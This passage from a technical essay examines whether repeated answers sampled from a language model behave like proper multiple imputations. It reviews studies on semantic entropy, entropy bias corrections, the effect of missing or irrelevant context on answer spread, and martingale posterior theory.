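Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change if the user asks again. The three wrong dates that one model gave for Kalai's birthday fit this description. An error that the model repeats every time is not a confabulation in this sense, and semantic entropy cannot detect it.

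Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models (three sizes of LLaMA 2, two of Falcon, and Mistral 7B) on 400 questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and maths problems. They withheld the passages containing the answers that come with some of the datasets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when given them. For each question they drew ten one-sentence answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer. They used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment between answers.

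The score they report, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Three alternatives scored about 0.1 less:

- Entropy without grouping by meaning scored 0.691.
- P(True) scored 0.698. This method shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main answer is true.
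- A classifier trained on the model's internal state, using examples labelled right or wrong, scored 0.687.

The count-based version did about as well as the probability-weighted one. With a score of 0.79, the right answer is still rated more uncertain than the wrong one in about one in five pairs. Some of these failures are consistent errors, since the test counted all wrong answers, not just arbitrary ones.

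Other failures come from the grouping. LLaMA 2 sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" as the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service. The software put these answers in separate groups because the year does not entail the day, so it flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation. OATML also describes the opposite error, in which the software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames.

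The spread also depends on temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the best detection at 0.5, because lower settings gave too little variety and higher ones too many poor answers. An entropy of 0.90 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings that produced it.

### Why a few draws give too low an entropy

An answer with probability 0.1 has a 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 chance of not appearing in ten independent draws, and a 0.59 chance of not appearing in five. The count-based formula assigns zero probability to any answer that did not appear, so it underestimates the entropy on average.

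To calculate this bias for the birthday example, suppose the model's true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.90. Estimates from ten draws average 0.78, and estimates from five average 0.67. A single draw always gives zero because its one group has a share of 1, so single imputation is the extreme case of this bias. The error is largest when the model's probabilities are spread most evenly. If the model gives 365 dates equal probability, the true entropy is 5.90, but no estimate from ten draws can exceed 2.30.

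Rubin's between variance avoids this problem, because dividing by m − 1 instead of m makes it correct on average for any number of draws. Entropy has no equivalent fix, because no unbiased estimator of it exists in general, as McCabe and Huang (2026) note in *SENECA*. There are many approximate corrections, mostly from ecology and information theory. *To BEE or not to BEE* (2025) compares 18 entropy estimators and warns that the bias can be severe when samples are few.

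Several corrections start from Turing's method, which Kalai and colleagues used to estimate the share of birthdays missing from the training text. Here it estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers that have not yet appeared. The estimate is the share of draws whose meaning occurred exactly once. In the example, only 12 June occurred once, so the estimated missing mass is 1/10.

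A 2003 formula by the statisticians Chao and Shen then makes two adjustments. It shrinks the observed shares by the missing mass, from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. It also divides each answer's entropy term by the probability that the answer would appear at least once in ten draws, which gives rare answers more weight. The estimate rises from 0.90 to 1.06. When all ten answers differ in meaning, the model is most likely to be guessing, but the formula fails because the estimated missing mass is 1.

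McCabe and colleagues measured the bias on five open models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used the probability-weighted entropy of 100 draws as a stand-in for the true value. Count-based estimates from ten draws were too low on average, and so were the probability-weighted ones. Their correction combines Turing's method with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. It had the smallest error on all four datasets. For biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model.

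Better estimates of entropy have improved the detection of wrong answers much less. McCabe and Huang tested several corrections on five open models and six datasets. Most of them, including their own, scored modestly higher than both versions of semantic entropy. Their correction and four others differed from one another by less than 0.001 in AUROC. Detection only requires ranking the questions, and an error that lowers most of the scores changes the ranking little. The correction matters more for judging how uncertain the model is about a particular question.

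An even simpler measure did slightly better and got the top score in McCabe and Huang's comparison. It estimates how many different meanings the model could produce, ignoring how common each one is. Kuhn and colleagues had already counted the distinct meanings among ten draws. On trivia questions, the draws contained 3.9 meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. This raw count scored 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy, so counting meanings seems to score higher than semantic entropy only after a correction for meanings that have not appeared.

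In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) use a Bayesian method to estimate semantic entropy from fewer draws. It starts from an assumption, learned from 200 other questions, about how many different meanings the answers to a question usually have. It also uses the probability of each reply as a minimum for the probability of its meaning. If the exact reply "3 May" has probability 0.5, its meaning must have a probability of at least 0.5. The method keeps drawing until the estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more draws. It matched the detection quality of the original method with 59% as many draws.

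### Cost, and cheaper alternatives

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, and considers about five answers plenty. The computation needed to generate answers grows in proportion to their number. Checking ten answers for entailment takes up to 45 comparisons, though fewer in practice because most answers join an existing group. Probes that predict semantic entropy from a model's internal state avoid generating the extra answers.

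The alternative that takes the least compute is the probability of a single answer. Ciosek and colleagues compared it with semantic entropy on one older model, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), and two newer ones, Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Mistral Small (24 billion). The table shows each method's AUROC score, averaged over four datasets.

| Measure | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
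| Probability of one answer | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Count-based semantic entropy, 2 draws | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Count-based semantic entropy, 5 draws | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Bayesian semantic entropy, 5 draws | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

With five draws, semantic entropy has the best average on every model, but its lead is smallest on Mistral Small, the largest of the three. On that model, two draws are no better than the probability of one answer. P(True) improves the most, from worse than guessing on Llama 2 to within 0.03 of count-based entropy on Mistral Small. Farquhar and colleagues also noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and expected it to become more competitive. But it doesn't save much computation, because in both studies the model reads its own sampled answers before judging.

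More recent work still favours sampling. McCabe and Huang found that a measure based on the probability of the model's single most likely answer ranked below the three best sampling methods. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that differences in phrasing inflate entropy computed word by word, and that modern models are so overconfident that its values cluster near zero, making hard questions difficult to distinguish from easy ones.

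As of late 2026, semantic entropy serves mainly as a standard baseline. *LProp* (November 2026) computes it for AI agents from ten draws, each a whole sequence of actions. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes later versions that use degrees of similarity instead of strict groups, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" need not count as fully different answers. The comparisons described here between semantic entropy and other measures used open models of at most 70 billion parameters, not the leading commercial systems. Sampling may have less of an advantage on those commercial systems if the trend for P(True) continues.

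## Do a model's answers spread out more when more information is missing?

In multiple imputation, the draws disagree more when more data are missing. In the weighing study, where the battery erased 40 readings, proper imputation gave a between variance of 0.667. It would have given 0.25 with 20 readings lost and 1.5 with 60. Van Buuren turns this into a test for language models, in which a model's repeated answers should spread out when someone removes part of the text that a question depends on.

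### Van Buuren's experiment

The questions came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which every answer is a short phrase from an accompanying paragraph. Van Buuren used 400 paragraphs with one question each. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini received the whole paragraph, the first 50%, 30% or 10% of it, or no paragraph. In each condition, it answered the question ten times at temperature 0.7, in one to three words. The software treated answers as the same if their text matched, ignoring small differences such as a missing article.

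For each set of ten answers, van Buuren calculated the vote share of the most common answer (called "confidence") and the entropy, without grouping answers by meaning. A third measure, the resolution ratio, is the fraction of the entropy that the supplied text removes. It equals (H₀ − H)/H₀, where H₀ is the entropy with no paragraph and H is the entropy with some or all of it. Van Buuren set the ratio to zero if the text raised the entropy or if H₀ was zero.

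The model always answered some questions correctly when it had the whole paragraph. Removing the paragraph affected its answers to these questions in three ways. The table gives one example of each, all from the same paragraph about American football. The last two columns describe the model's answers without the paragraph.

| Regime | Share of the 400 questions | Question | Answer with the paragraph | Answers without it | Vote share | Entropy |
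|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 13.5% | Which NFL team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? | Denver Broncos | Denver Broncos every time | 1.0 | 0 |
| Consistently wrong | 10.2% | What does AFC stand for? | American Football Conference | Asian Football Confederation | 1.0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 43.8% | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? | Golden anniversary | Celebration of Champions (twice), Celebration of greatness, Legacy Game, Broncos vs. Panthers | 0.4 | 1.33 |

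The remaining 32.5% of questions fit none of these regimes. By van Buuren's definitions, the model failed to answer these correctly in at least one of ten draws, even with the whole paragraph.

The AFC example is close to literal single imputation. The question didn't specify the sport, and the model filled it in the same way every time. AFC does stand for the Asian Football Confederation, so the answer is wrong only because the paragraph was about a different sport.

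As van Buuren removed more text, accuracy fell and entropy rose at every step. Entropy was about 80% lower with the whole paragraph than with no paragraph. The vote share also fell as text was removed, but more slowly than accuracy. The gap between the two was largest in a "context-sensitive" subset of 148 questions, where accuracy without the paragraph was 0.05 and the vote share was still 0.52. Van Buuren concludes that entropy meets the imputation criterion and the vote share does not.

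### Is entropy better than the vote share?

The vote share did respond to the missing text, falling in the subset from 1.00 to 0.52 when the paragraph was removed. It started at 1.00 because questions entered the subset only if their entropy with the whole paragraph was at most 0.05. The smallest nonzero entropy for ten draws is 0.33, so all ten must have agreed. Van Buuren's objection is to how high the vote share remained, because an answer given in half the draws should be right more than 5% of the time.

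Part of that gap comes from how van Buuren chose the subset. It includes only questions on which accuracy fell by at least 0.6, which leaves out those the model could usually guess without the paragraph and so makes the model look more overconfident. The full sample has no such filter, but the vote share was still too high, and the excess grew as the text got shorter.

The subset's selection rule also favours entropy. The subset includes only questions with an entropy of at least 0.5 without the paragraph, so entropy rises on every question when the paragraph is removed, and the whole paragraph always has a resolution ratio of 1. Van Buuren acknowledges this and reports the main results on the full sample.

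In the full sample, entropy predicts accuracy only slightly better than vote share does. Van Buuren fitted one curve predicting each question's accuracy from its entropy and another from its vote share, and compared their R², the share of the variation in accuracy that each curve explains. The difference was largest with half the paragraph, where R² was 0.243 for entropy and 0.186 for vote share, so even entropy left about three quarters of the variation unexplained. The difference was 0.037 in the two conditions with less text. With 400 questions, each R² has a standard error of roughly 0.04, although the error in the difference is smaller because both curves use the same questions.

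Accuracy is computed from the same ten answers as vote share and entropy, so some of the relationship is automatic. If all ten answers are right, vote share must be 1 and entropy 0, apart from differences in wording. A stricter test would measure spread on one set of sampled answers and accuracy on another.

Neither measure can detect consistently wrong answers. Without the paragraph, the answers to 95 questions in the first two regimes had no spread, and the model was wrong on 41 of those questions (43%). On the AFC question, the paragraph changed every draw from wrong to right, but the resolution ratio is zero because there was no entropy to remove. At least 95 of the 400 questions score zero for this reason, so the average ratio could not exceed 0.76. Van Buuren's figure for the whole paragraph is 0.81, which suggests that it was calculated from average entropies or without those questions.

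### Right direction, wrong size

A spread that grows as more information is missing can still be much too small. In the weighing study, the between variance from drawing around a fixed mean also grew with the number of lost readings but was always too small.

Van Buuren compares the vote share with accuracy, which shows that the vote share is too high. We can't check entropy this way, because nobody knows how much entropy the answers to a SQuAD question should have when half the paragraph is missing. Removing half the text does not necessarily remove half the information. The first half of a paragraph is as good as the whole if the answer is in the first sentence, but it may not help at all if the answer is in the last.

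The two measures describe the same ten draws, however, so if the most common answer appears too often, the entropy will usually be too low. Ten draws with a vote share of 0.5 have an entropy between 0.69 and 1.50, depending on how the other five divide. Pure guessing among a very large number of answers would give an entropy close to the maximum of 2.30.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tests the size of the spread on problems where the correct entropy can be calculated. The entropy of the model's raw probabilities for the candidate answers had essentially no correlation with the correct entropy (−0.001), but after calibration the correlation was 0.742. Repeated draws estimate a model's raw probabilities, so their spread would probably need a similar correction.

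### Adding clues instead of removing text

If a model's answers spread out when information is missing, they should converge as information is added. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models one clue at a time and asking for a guess after each. In one game the model had to name a city, and learning that it was inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia was not enough to identify it as Bogor, Indonesia. The other tests were a game of twenty questions and two sets of trivia questions with increasingly specific clues.

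They tested four open models: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models of similar sizes. For each guess, they measured the share of sampled answers that agreed with it. They then scored how agreement changed as clues were added, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that agreement rose with every clue and 0 means no overall trend. The scores were between 0.38 and 0.55 on the trivia questions and between 0.03 and 0.36 in the city game, where agreement barely rose with added clues in some models. Agreement in the city game was also far too high compared with accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B named the right city 19% of the time on average, and its agreement differed from its accuracy by an average of 57 percentage points.

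Zhang and colleagues also checked whether agreement rose just because the conversation got longer. They replaced a real clue with an empty exchange, such as asking whether this was a valid hint and answering yes. In the city game, a real clue raised agreement by an average of 9.8 points across the four models, while an empty one lowered it by 1.8. The city result supports van Buuren's reading, but in twenty questions a real clue raised agreement by only 1.7 points and an empty one by 0.8.

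In the city game, asking the model directly whether information was missing worked better. Zhang and colleagues asked it whether the clues left only one possible answer, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. For Llama 3.1 70B, this reduced the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 57 points to 5. On the trivia questions, sampling was often about as well calibrated as this method.

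### Irrelevant and misleading documents

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results in the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. When the search fails, the prompt still contains text that does not help, whereas in van Buuren's no-paragraph condition it contains no supporting text.

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, found that such text can reduce the spread almost as much as a useful document. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 factual questions from two older models. One of their measures estimates roughly how many different meanings the ten answers contain:

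| Document in the prompt | Llama 2 (7 billion) | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 4.18 |
| Irrelevant | 2.28 | 1.08 |
| Relevant | 1.17 | 1.08 |

The irrelevant documents did not make the answers more accurate. For Mistral, they reduced the spread as much as the relevant ones did, so a resolution ratio based on this measure would make the two kinds of document look equally informative.

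On questions where Llama 2 gave the same main answer with and without the irrelevant document, the spread hardly changed (2.27 and 2.22). The fall therefore came from questions where the document changed the answer. The model may have repeatedly taken a wrong answer from the document, or repeatedly replied that the document did not contain the answer.

Misleading text has a similar effect. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) compared answers given with no context, correct context and misleading context, and scored the uncertainty of each response. Correct context fixed some wrong answers and lowered their uncertainty. Misleading context turned some right answers into wrong ones, and their uncertainty stayed low. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) explains why resampling doesn't help here. If the search returns the same documents each time, agreement between draws shows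 only that the model reads those documents consistently. In imputation terms, the draws vary the answer but keep the filled-in context the same.

In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) got results closer to van Buuren's with a different measure. They turned each task into a multiple-choice question and used conformal prediction, which returns a set of options large enough to include the right one about 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. With Llama 3.1 8B, basic retrieval reduced the average set from 2.59 options to 1.94 on scientific claims, and from 4.64 to 2.46 on questions about a large code repository. It made little difference on health claims or olympiad maths. When they added ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones, uncertainty rose for most retrieval methods on two of three tasks. The exception was a coding task that the model already did well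 without retrieval.

These sets have an advantage over raw spread because the method chooses their size using other questions with known answers. If irrelevant documents make the model less accurate, the sets have to grow to keep including the right answer, even if the model's probabilities are no more spread out.

### Newer models and stated confidence

The studies of leading commercial models from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure a model's stated confidence, or whether its answers mention the missing information, rather than how much the answers vary, so they bear on van Buuren's result only indirectly.

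A model's stated confidence often changes too little, or in the wrong direction. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed two irrelevant passages beside one containing the right answer, and two small open models reported higher confidence than with the right passage alone. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) replaced the right option in 500 medical multiple-choice questions with "insufficient information". GPT-5's average stated confidence fell only from 0.81 to 0.69, and it chose a wrong option 81% of the time. This second result is weak evidence about missing information, because the questions lost only the right option and kept all their medical details.

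A cleaner comparison removes relevant and irrelevant details separately. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) did this for a system that matches patients to clinical trials and gives a confidence score for whether the patient's record contains enough information. Removing details that did not matter for the trial changed the score only slightly, while removing critical ones lowered it more. Van Buuren's experiment has no condition that removes only irrelevant details, so it can't separate the effect of losing relevant information from that of a shorter prompt.

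Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and gave the rest to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Models from other companies judged the replies, and the share that answered confidently as if nothing were missing ranged from 8% for Opus to 33% for Gemini. The true rates may be higher, because on a sample of 50 replies the model judges said 66% to 84% handled the gap properly, while two independent clinicians said 52% and 70%. Afrasyab also checked the 33 different prompts behind that sample and found that 14 could still be answered after the cut, which is the same weakness as in van Buuren's truncation.

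Most of these replies acknowledged the gap, which creates a problem for the imputation criterion. If a model asks for the missing details in all ten draws, the entropy is zero once the replies are grouped by meaning, even though the information is missing and the model has responded well. Van Buuren's experiment largely avoided this problem by asking for answers of one to three words, but it could be common with longer replies. In *I Don't Know* (2026), systems given irrelevant documents replied with uncertainty, usually "I don't know" and an explanation, in 114 of 120 runs with a GPT model and in all 120 with a Mistral model. Researchers therefore have to count abstentions separately and calculate the spread only from the draws that fill the gap.

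## Are repeated answers from one model proper multiple imputations?

Proper imputation in the weighing study drew a new mean for each completed dataset. Sampling ten answers from a language model looks more like drawing values around a fixed mean, because the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same from one draw to the next. Van Buuren, for example, took every answer from the same copy of gpt-4o-mini. Repeated answers from one model therefore seem to be improper multiple imputations.

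### What one set of parameters leaves out

Many different settings of a model's parameters could fit the same training text about equally well. A full account of the uncertainty would average over them:

p(s | x, D) = average of p(s | x, θ) over the settings θ, weighted by how plausible D makes each one

where s is an answer, x is the prompt and D is the training data. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, explain that Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, replaced this average with p(s | x, θ) for a single θ because today's models are so large.

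Suppose a developer trains three models on the same text from different random starting points, then asks each for the birthday of a minor public figure. The first always answers 3 May, the second 5 March and the third 12 June. The entropy of each model's answers is zero, but the entropy of the three models' pooled answers is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Someone who samples only the first model will get 3 May however many draws they take, so they won't see that the models disagree.

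In *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024) split a model's total uncertainty into two terms. The first, which they call aleatoric (due to chance), is the model's semantic entropy. The second, which they call epistemic (due to lack of knowledge), is the average divergence between the model's answers and those of other models that the training data make plausible. The labels fit a birthday badly, since a birthday is a fixed fact, but the split shows that semantic entropy leaves out the second term, which they consider particularly hard to estimate for models with billions of parameters.

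The missing term may be small for well-documented facts. In the weighing study, allowing for uncertainty about the mean widened the spread for one person from 10 kg to only 10.1 kg, because 60 readings are enough to estimate the mean fairly well. Models trained on the same text will probably agree about a fact that appears in it thousands of times. The text provides much less evidence about a birthday that appears once or never, and models tend to fabricate answers to such questions.

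### What ensembles restore

The direct remedy is an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions the user averages. Its members can disagree, which restores some of the missing term. Five models take about five times as much computation to train and run as one.

An ensemble can also measure the wrong uncertainty. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) used 50 neural networks to predict how often readers would click on new articles from their headlines. The ensemble's intervals for an article's click rate had extremely poor coverage. Cai and colleagues think this is because the networks' disagreement reflects uncertainty about the average click rate of articles with a given headline, but the intervals had to cover the rate of one particular article. The same mistake in the weighing study would be to report the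 standard error of the mean as the uncertainty about one person's weight.

### Can a model with fixed parameters make proper draws?

The best reply to the objection is that it confuses the language model's parameters with the population's. The researcher's software for proper imputation is also fixed, but each time it runs, it draws a new mean and then 40 weights around that mean. The hypothesis about the population has to vary between runs, and a fixed program can vary it.

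A language model could do something similar. Pretraining penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the word that came next. If the evidence leaves three birthdays equally plausible, a model minimises its expected penalty by giving each a probability of one third. A single model that predicted this well would already have averaged over the hypotheses, and its answers would have the entropy of 1.10 that the three overconfident models showed only when pooled. Cai and colleagues argue that a model must implicitly perform Bayesian inference to reach a low prediction loss, weighing hypotheses by their prior plausibility and their fit to the data.

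Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, provide the statistical theory for this reply. They argue that uncertainty about a parameter comes from missing observations, since anyone who had seen the entire population could simply calculate its mean. Uncertainty about the mean is therefore uncertainty about the people nobody has weighed, and a statistician can express it by imputing them. They call the procedure predictive resampling:

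1. Start from the observed data and a rule that gives a probability distribution for the next observation.
2. Draw one value from that distribution.
3. Add the value to the data as if it were real, and update the distribution.
4. Repeat until the population is complete, or until the estimate has settled down.
5. Calculate the estimand from the completed population and record it.
6. Go back to the real data and start again. The spread of the recorded estimates is the uncertainty about the estimand.

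In the weighing study, the researcher would draw a weight for person 61 from a normal distribution centred on 70 kg with a standard deviation of 10.1 kg. If the draw is 90 kg, the mean of the 61 people becomes 70.3 kg, and the draw for person 62 is centred on that. An early heavy draw therefore makes later heavy draws slightly more likely. Over many repetitions, the mean of all 100 people has a variance of 100 × (1/60 − 1/100) = 0.667, the same between-imputation variance that proper imputation gives, although no step draws a population mean. If the researcher instead takes all 40 draws from the first distribution, the variance is only 0.41, almost the same as when the mean is held fixed.

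A theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 shows that this equivalence is general. If the predictions come from an ordinary Bayesian model, repeatedly imputing an endless series of observations and calculating the parameter from each series gives exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule would give. In an example from Fong and colleagues, Bayes' rule applied to ten observations gives an estimate of 1.84 for the unknown mean, with a standard deviation of 0.30. They impute another 1,000 values many times, and the resulting means closely match that distribution. They also allow prediction rules that do not come from a Bayesian model, provided the estimates converge. The estimates converge if adding an imputed value does not change the prediction on average. A sequence of predictions with this property is a martingale, so they call the resulting distribution the martingale posterior.

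### Separate draws and long sequences

A coin shows why the values have to come in a sequence. In each row of this table, the chance of heads on the next toss is 0.5.

| What is known about the coin | 100 separate predictions of the next toss | Share of heads in generated sequences of 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| It is fair | About 50 heads | Close to 0.5 every time (standard deviation 0.05) |
| Its bias could be anything from 0 to 1, all equally likely | About 50 heads | Varies widely between sequences (standard deviation 0.29) |
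| It has two heads or two tails, equally likely | About 50 heads | Either 0 or 1 |

Separate predictions look the same in all three cases, so we need sequences, in which each toss depends on the earlier ones, to tell how uncertain the coin's bias is. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) make the same point formally in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*: whole sample paths determine the distribution of the bias, while one-step samples do not.

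Whether repeated answers are proper therefore depends on the question. Someone who asks for a birthday wants that one value, so each separate answer is a draw of the estimand. If the model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are what the evidence supports, they contain all the uncertainty about the date, and sampling separate answers is enough. But if a researcher wants the mean of 100 people's weights and asks for the 40 missing ones in 40 separate conversations, the variance will be too small even if every prediction is perfect. The model would have to generate the 40 weights in one sequence, each depending on those before it, and the researcher would have to repeat the sequence several times.

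### Generating missing outcomes to guide decisions

Cai and colleagues built a working system on this idea. A news site has ten new articles and must choose one to show each visitor. Showing the article with the best record so far earns clicks now, while showing a less tested one provides information that may earn more clicks later. For each visitor, their program takes the clicks recorded so far, generates each article's missing future clicks one at a time, and averages that article's real and generated clicks. It shows the article with the highest average, records what the visitor does, and discards the generated data. The average for an article with few real clicks varies widely from one run to the next, so it is sometimes the highest and the article gets shown.

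They note that when a Bayesian model supplies the predictions, the sampling is the same as in multiple imputation. On 2,280 articles outside the training data, the intervals from generated clicks had the intended coverage.

They also ran the program with the same trained model but drew from it in different ways. When the program generated only one click per article, chance differences between single visitors hid the differences between articles, and it never stopped choosing partly at random. When it averaged many separate predictions of the next click, the average reproduced the model's current estimate, so the program kept choosing the current favourite and never learned enough about the other articles.

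Their guarantee limits the regret, which is the average reward per visitor lost by not always showing the best article. With A articles, T visitors and rewards between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ √(A ln A / 2T) + √(A × excess loss / 2)

The excess loss is how much worse the model predicts a full sequence of T outcomes than a perfect predictor would. The guarantee doesn't require the model to be Bayesian, but it does assume that outcomes for different articles are independent, that the order of visitors carries no information, and that new tasks resemble those in the training data.

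The excess loss must be very small. With ten articles and 10,000 visitors, the first term is 0.03. A total excess loss of only 0.01 over the whole sequence makes the second term 0.22, and more visitors do not reduce it. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choices that depend on who the visitor is, and its bound also depends on the model only through the model's prediction loss.

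These results do not show that a chatbot can do the same. Cai and colleagues trained their models on complete records of past articles. A language model read the headlines, but a fixed function summarised the earlier clicks, so the order of the clicks could not affect the predictions. A general-purpose language model reads its examples in order, so their order can affect its predictions.

### Testing language models for coherence

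Falck and colleagues tested whether general-purpose models meet the martingale condition. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and the company has a language model generate the other 50. Nothing distinguishes patient 51 from patient 100, so the model should predict the same chance of recovery for both, on average over the patients it generates in between. If the prediction drifts, the model is treating its own output as new evidence, which they call "introspective hallucinations".

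They compared sequences generated by language models with those of a standard Bayesian model, using three kinds of artificial data: coin tosses, numbers from a normal distribution, and short texts recording whether patients had a symptom and a disease. The language models, all now old, were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4.

- With 50 real coin tosses in the prompt, most models stayed within the Bayesian range when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 often did not. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100.
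- With 100 real numbers in the prompt and 50 generated ones, every model they tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the condition, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian model in other settings.
- On the patient texts, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated.

Falck and colleagues also checked whether the spread between sequences shrank at the Bayesian rate as the prompt included more real tosses. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt included few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. They concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a Bayesian way.

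A later paper, *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025), accepts the violations but disputes how much they matter. It measured how far the predictions of two Qwen2.5 models were from Bayesian ones. After 256 examples, the gap for a binary outcome was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion one. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones than to those from a rule that treats the observed frequencies as exact, especially when there were few examples. That rule is the counterpart of drawing around a fixed mean, so the result is some evidence that a model with fixed parameters can make nearly proper predictions.

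However, small errors add up over a long sequence. If the gap stayed at 0.020 bits per outcome, it would total 2 bits over 100 generated outcomes. With an excess loss that large, Cai and colleagues' bound for ten articles would exceed 1, the maximum possible loss, so it would guarantee nothing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran the test on ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of artificial data. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question many times in a row, with the earlier answers in view. On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five separately sampled answers into the prompt removed most of this early drift. *Position* (2025) reports a similar pattern in networks trained on simulated datasets to imitate Bayesian prediction. Falck and colleagues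 found the opposite for coin tosses, where short sequences behaved better than long ones. However, they supplied 50 real observations, while Kim and colleagues supplied none.

Probabilities that settled were not necessarily good. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama got 78% right when asked directly and 50% when it answered in sequence without the sampled answers in the prompt. Including those answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Calibration, measured as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, improved from 0.25 to 0.13 on a set of general-knowledge questions but worsened from 0.11 to 0.20 on the common-sense ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale condition is necessary for valid Bayesian inference but does not ensure calibration.

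It is also unclear what a sequence of answers to one factual question should look like. The question has one fixed answer, like the coin with two heads or two tails. If the model treated its first answer as an observation of the truth, it would repeat that answer every time, and the later answers would add no information.

Statisticians disagree about whether the condition is necessary. *TabMGP* (2025) argues that a prediction rule can violate it and still give a valid distribution for the estimand, as long as its predictions converge. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee coverage. Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, give a regression example in which the prediction rule misdescribes the data and a 95% interval contains the true value only 78.5% of the time. Their remedy is to start each generated sequence from a bootstrap resample of the real data,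 which takes no extra simulation. One could try the same with a language model by resampling the examples in its prompt, but this would not help with a birthday question, which comes with no data to resample.

### Temperature and post-training

The case for fixed parameters assumes that the draws follow the probabilities the model learned in pretraining. In practice, sampling settings and later training change those probabilities.

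Temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.7, which van Buuren used, they become about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05, and the entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.76. For longer answers, the effect is less simple because the software applies the temperature at every word. Some software also discards the least likely words before sampling. Dropping the third answer at temperature 1 would leave probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, with an entropy of 0.64.

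A higher temperature increases the spread but cannot make improper draws proper. It flattens the probabilities by the same formula for every question, but the uncertainty missing from a single model should be larger for rarely documented facts. It also does little for the most overconfident answers, since an answer with a probability of 0.999 at a temperature of 1 still has a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1.5.

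Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, can narrow the answers further. If the probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are accurate, a model that samples from them will be right 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of the time, while one that always gives the most likely answer will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore favours putting all the probability on one answer, whereas pretraining favours keeping all three.

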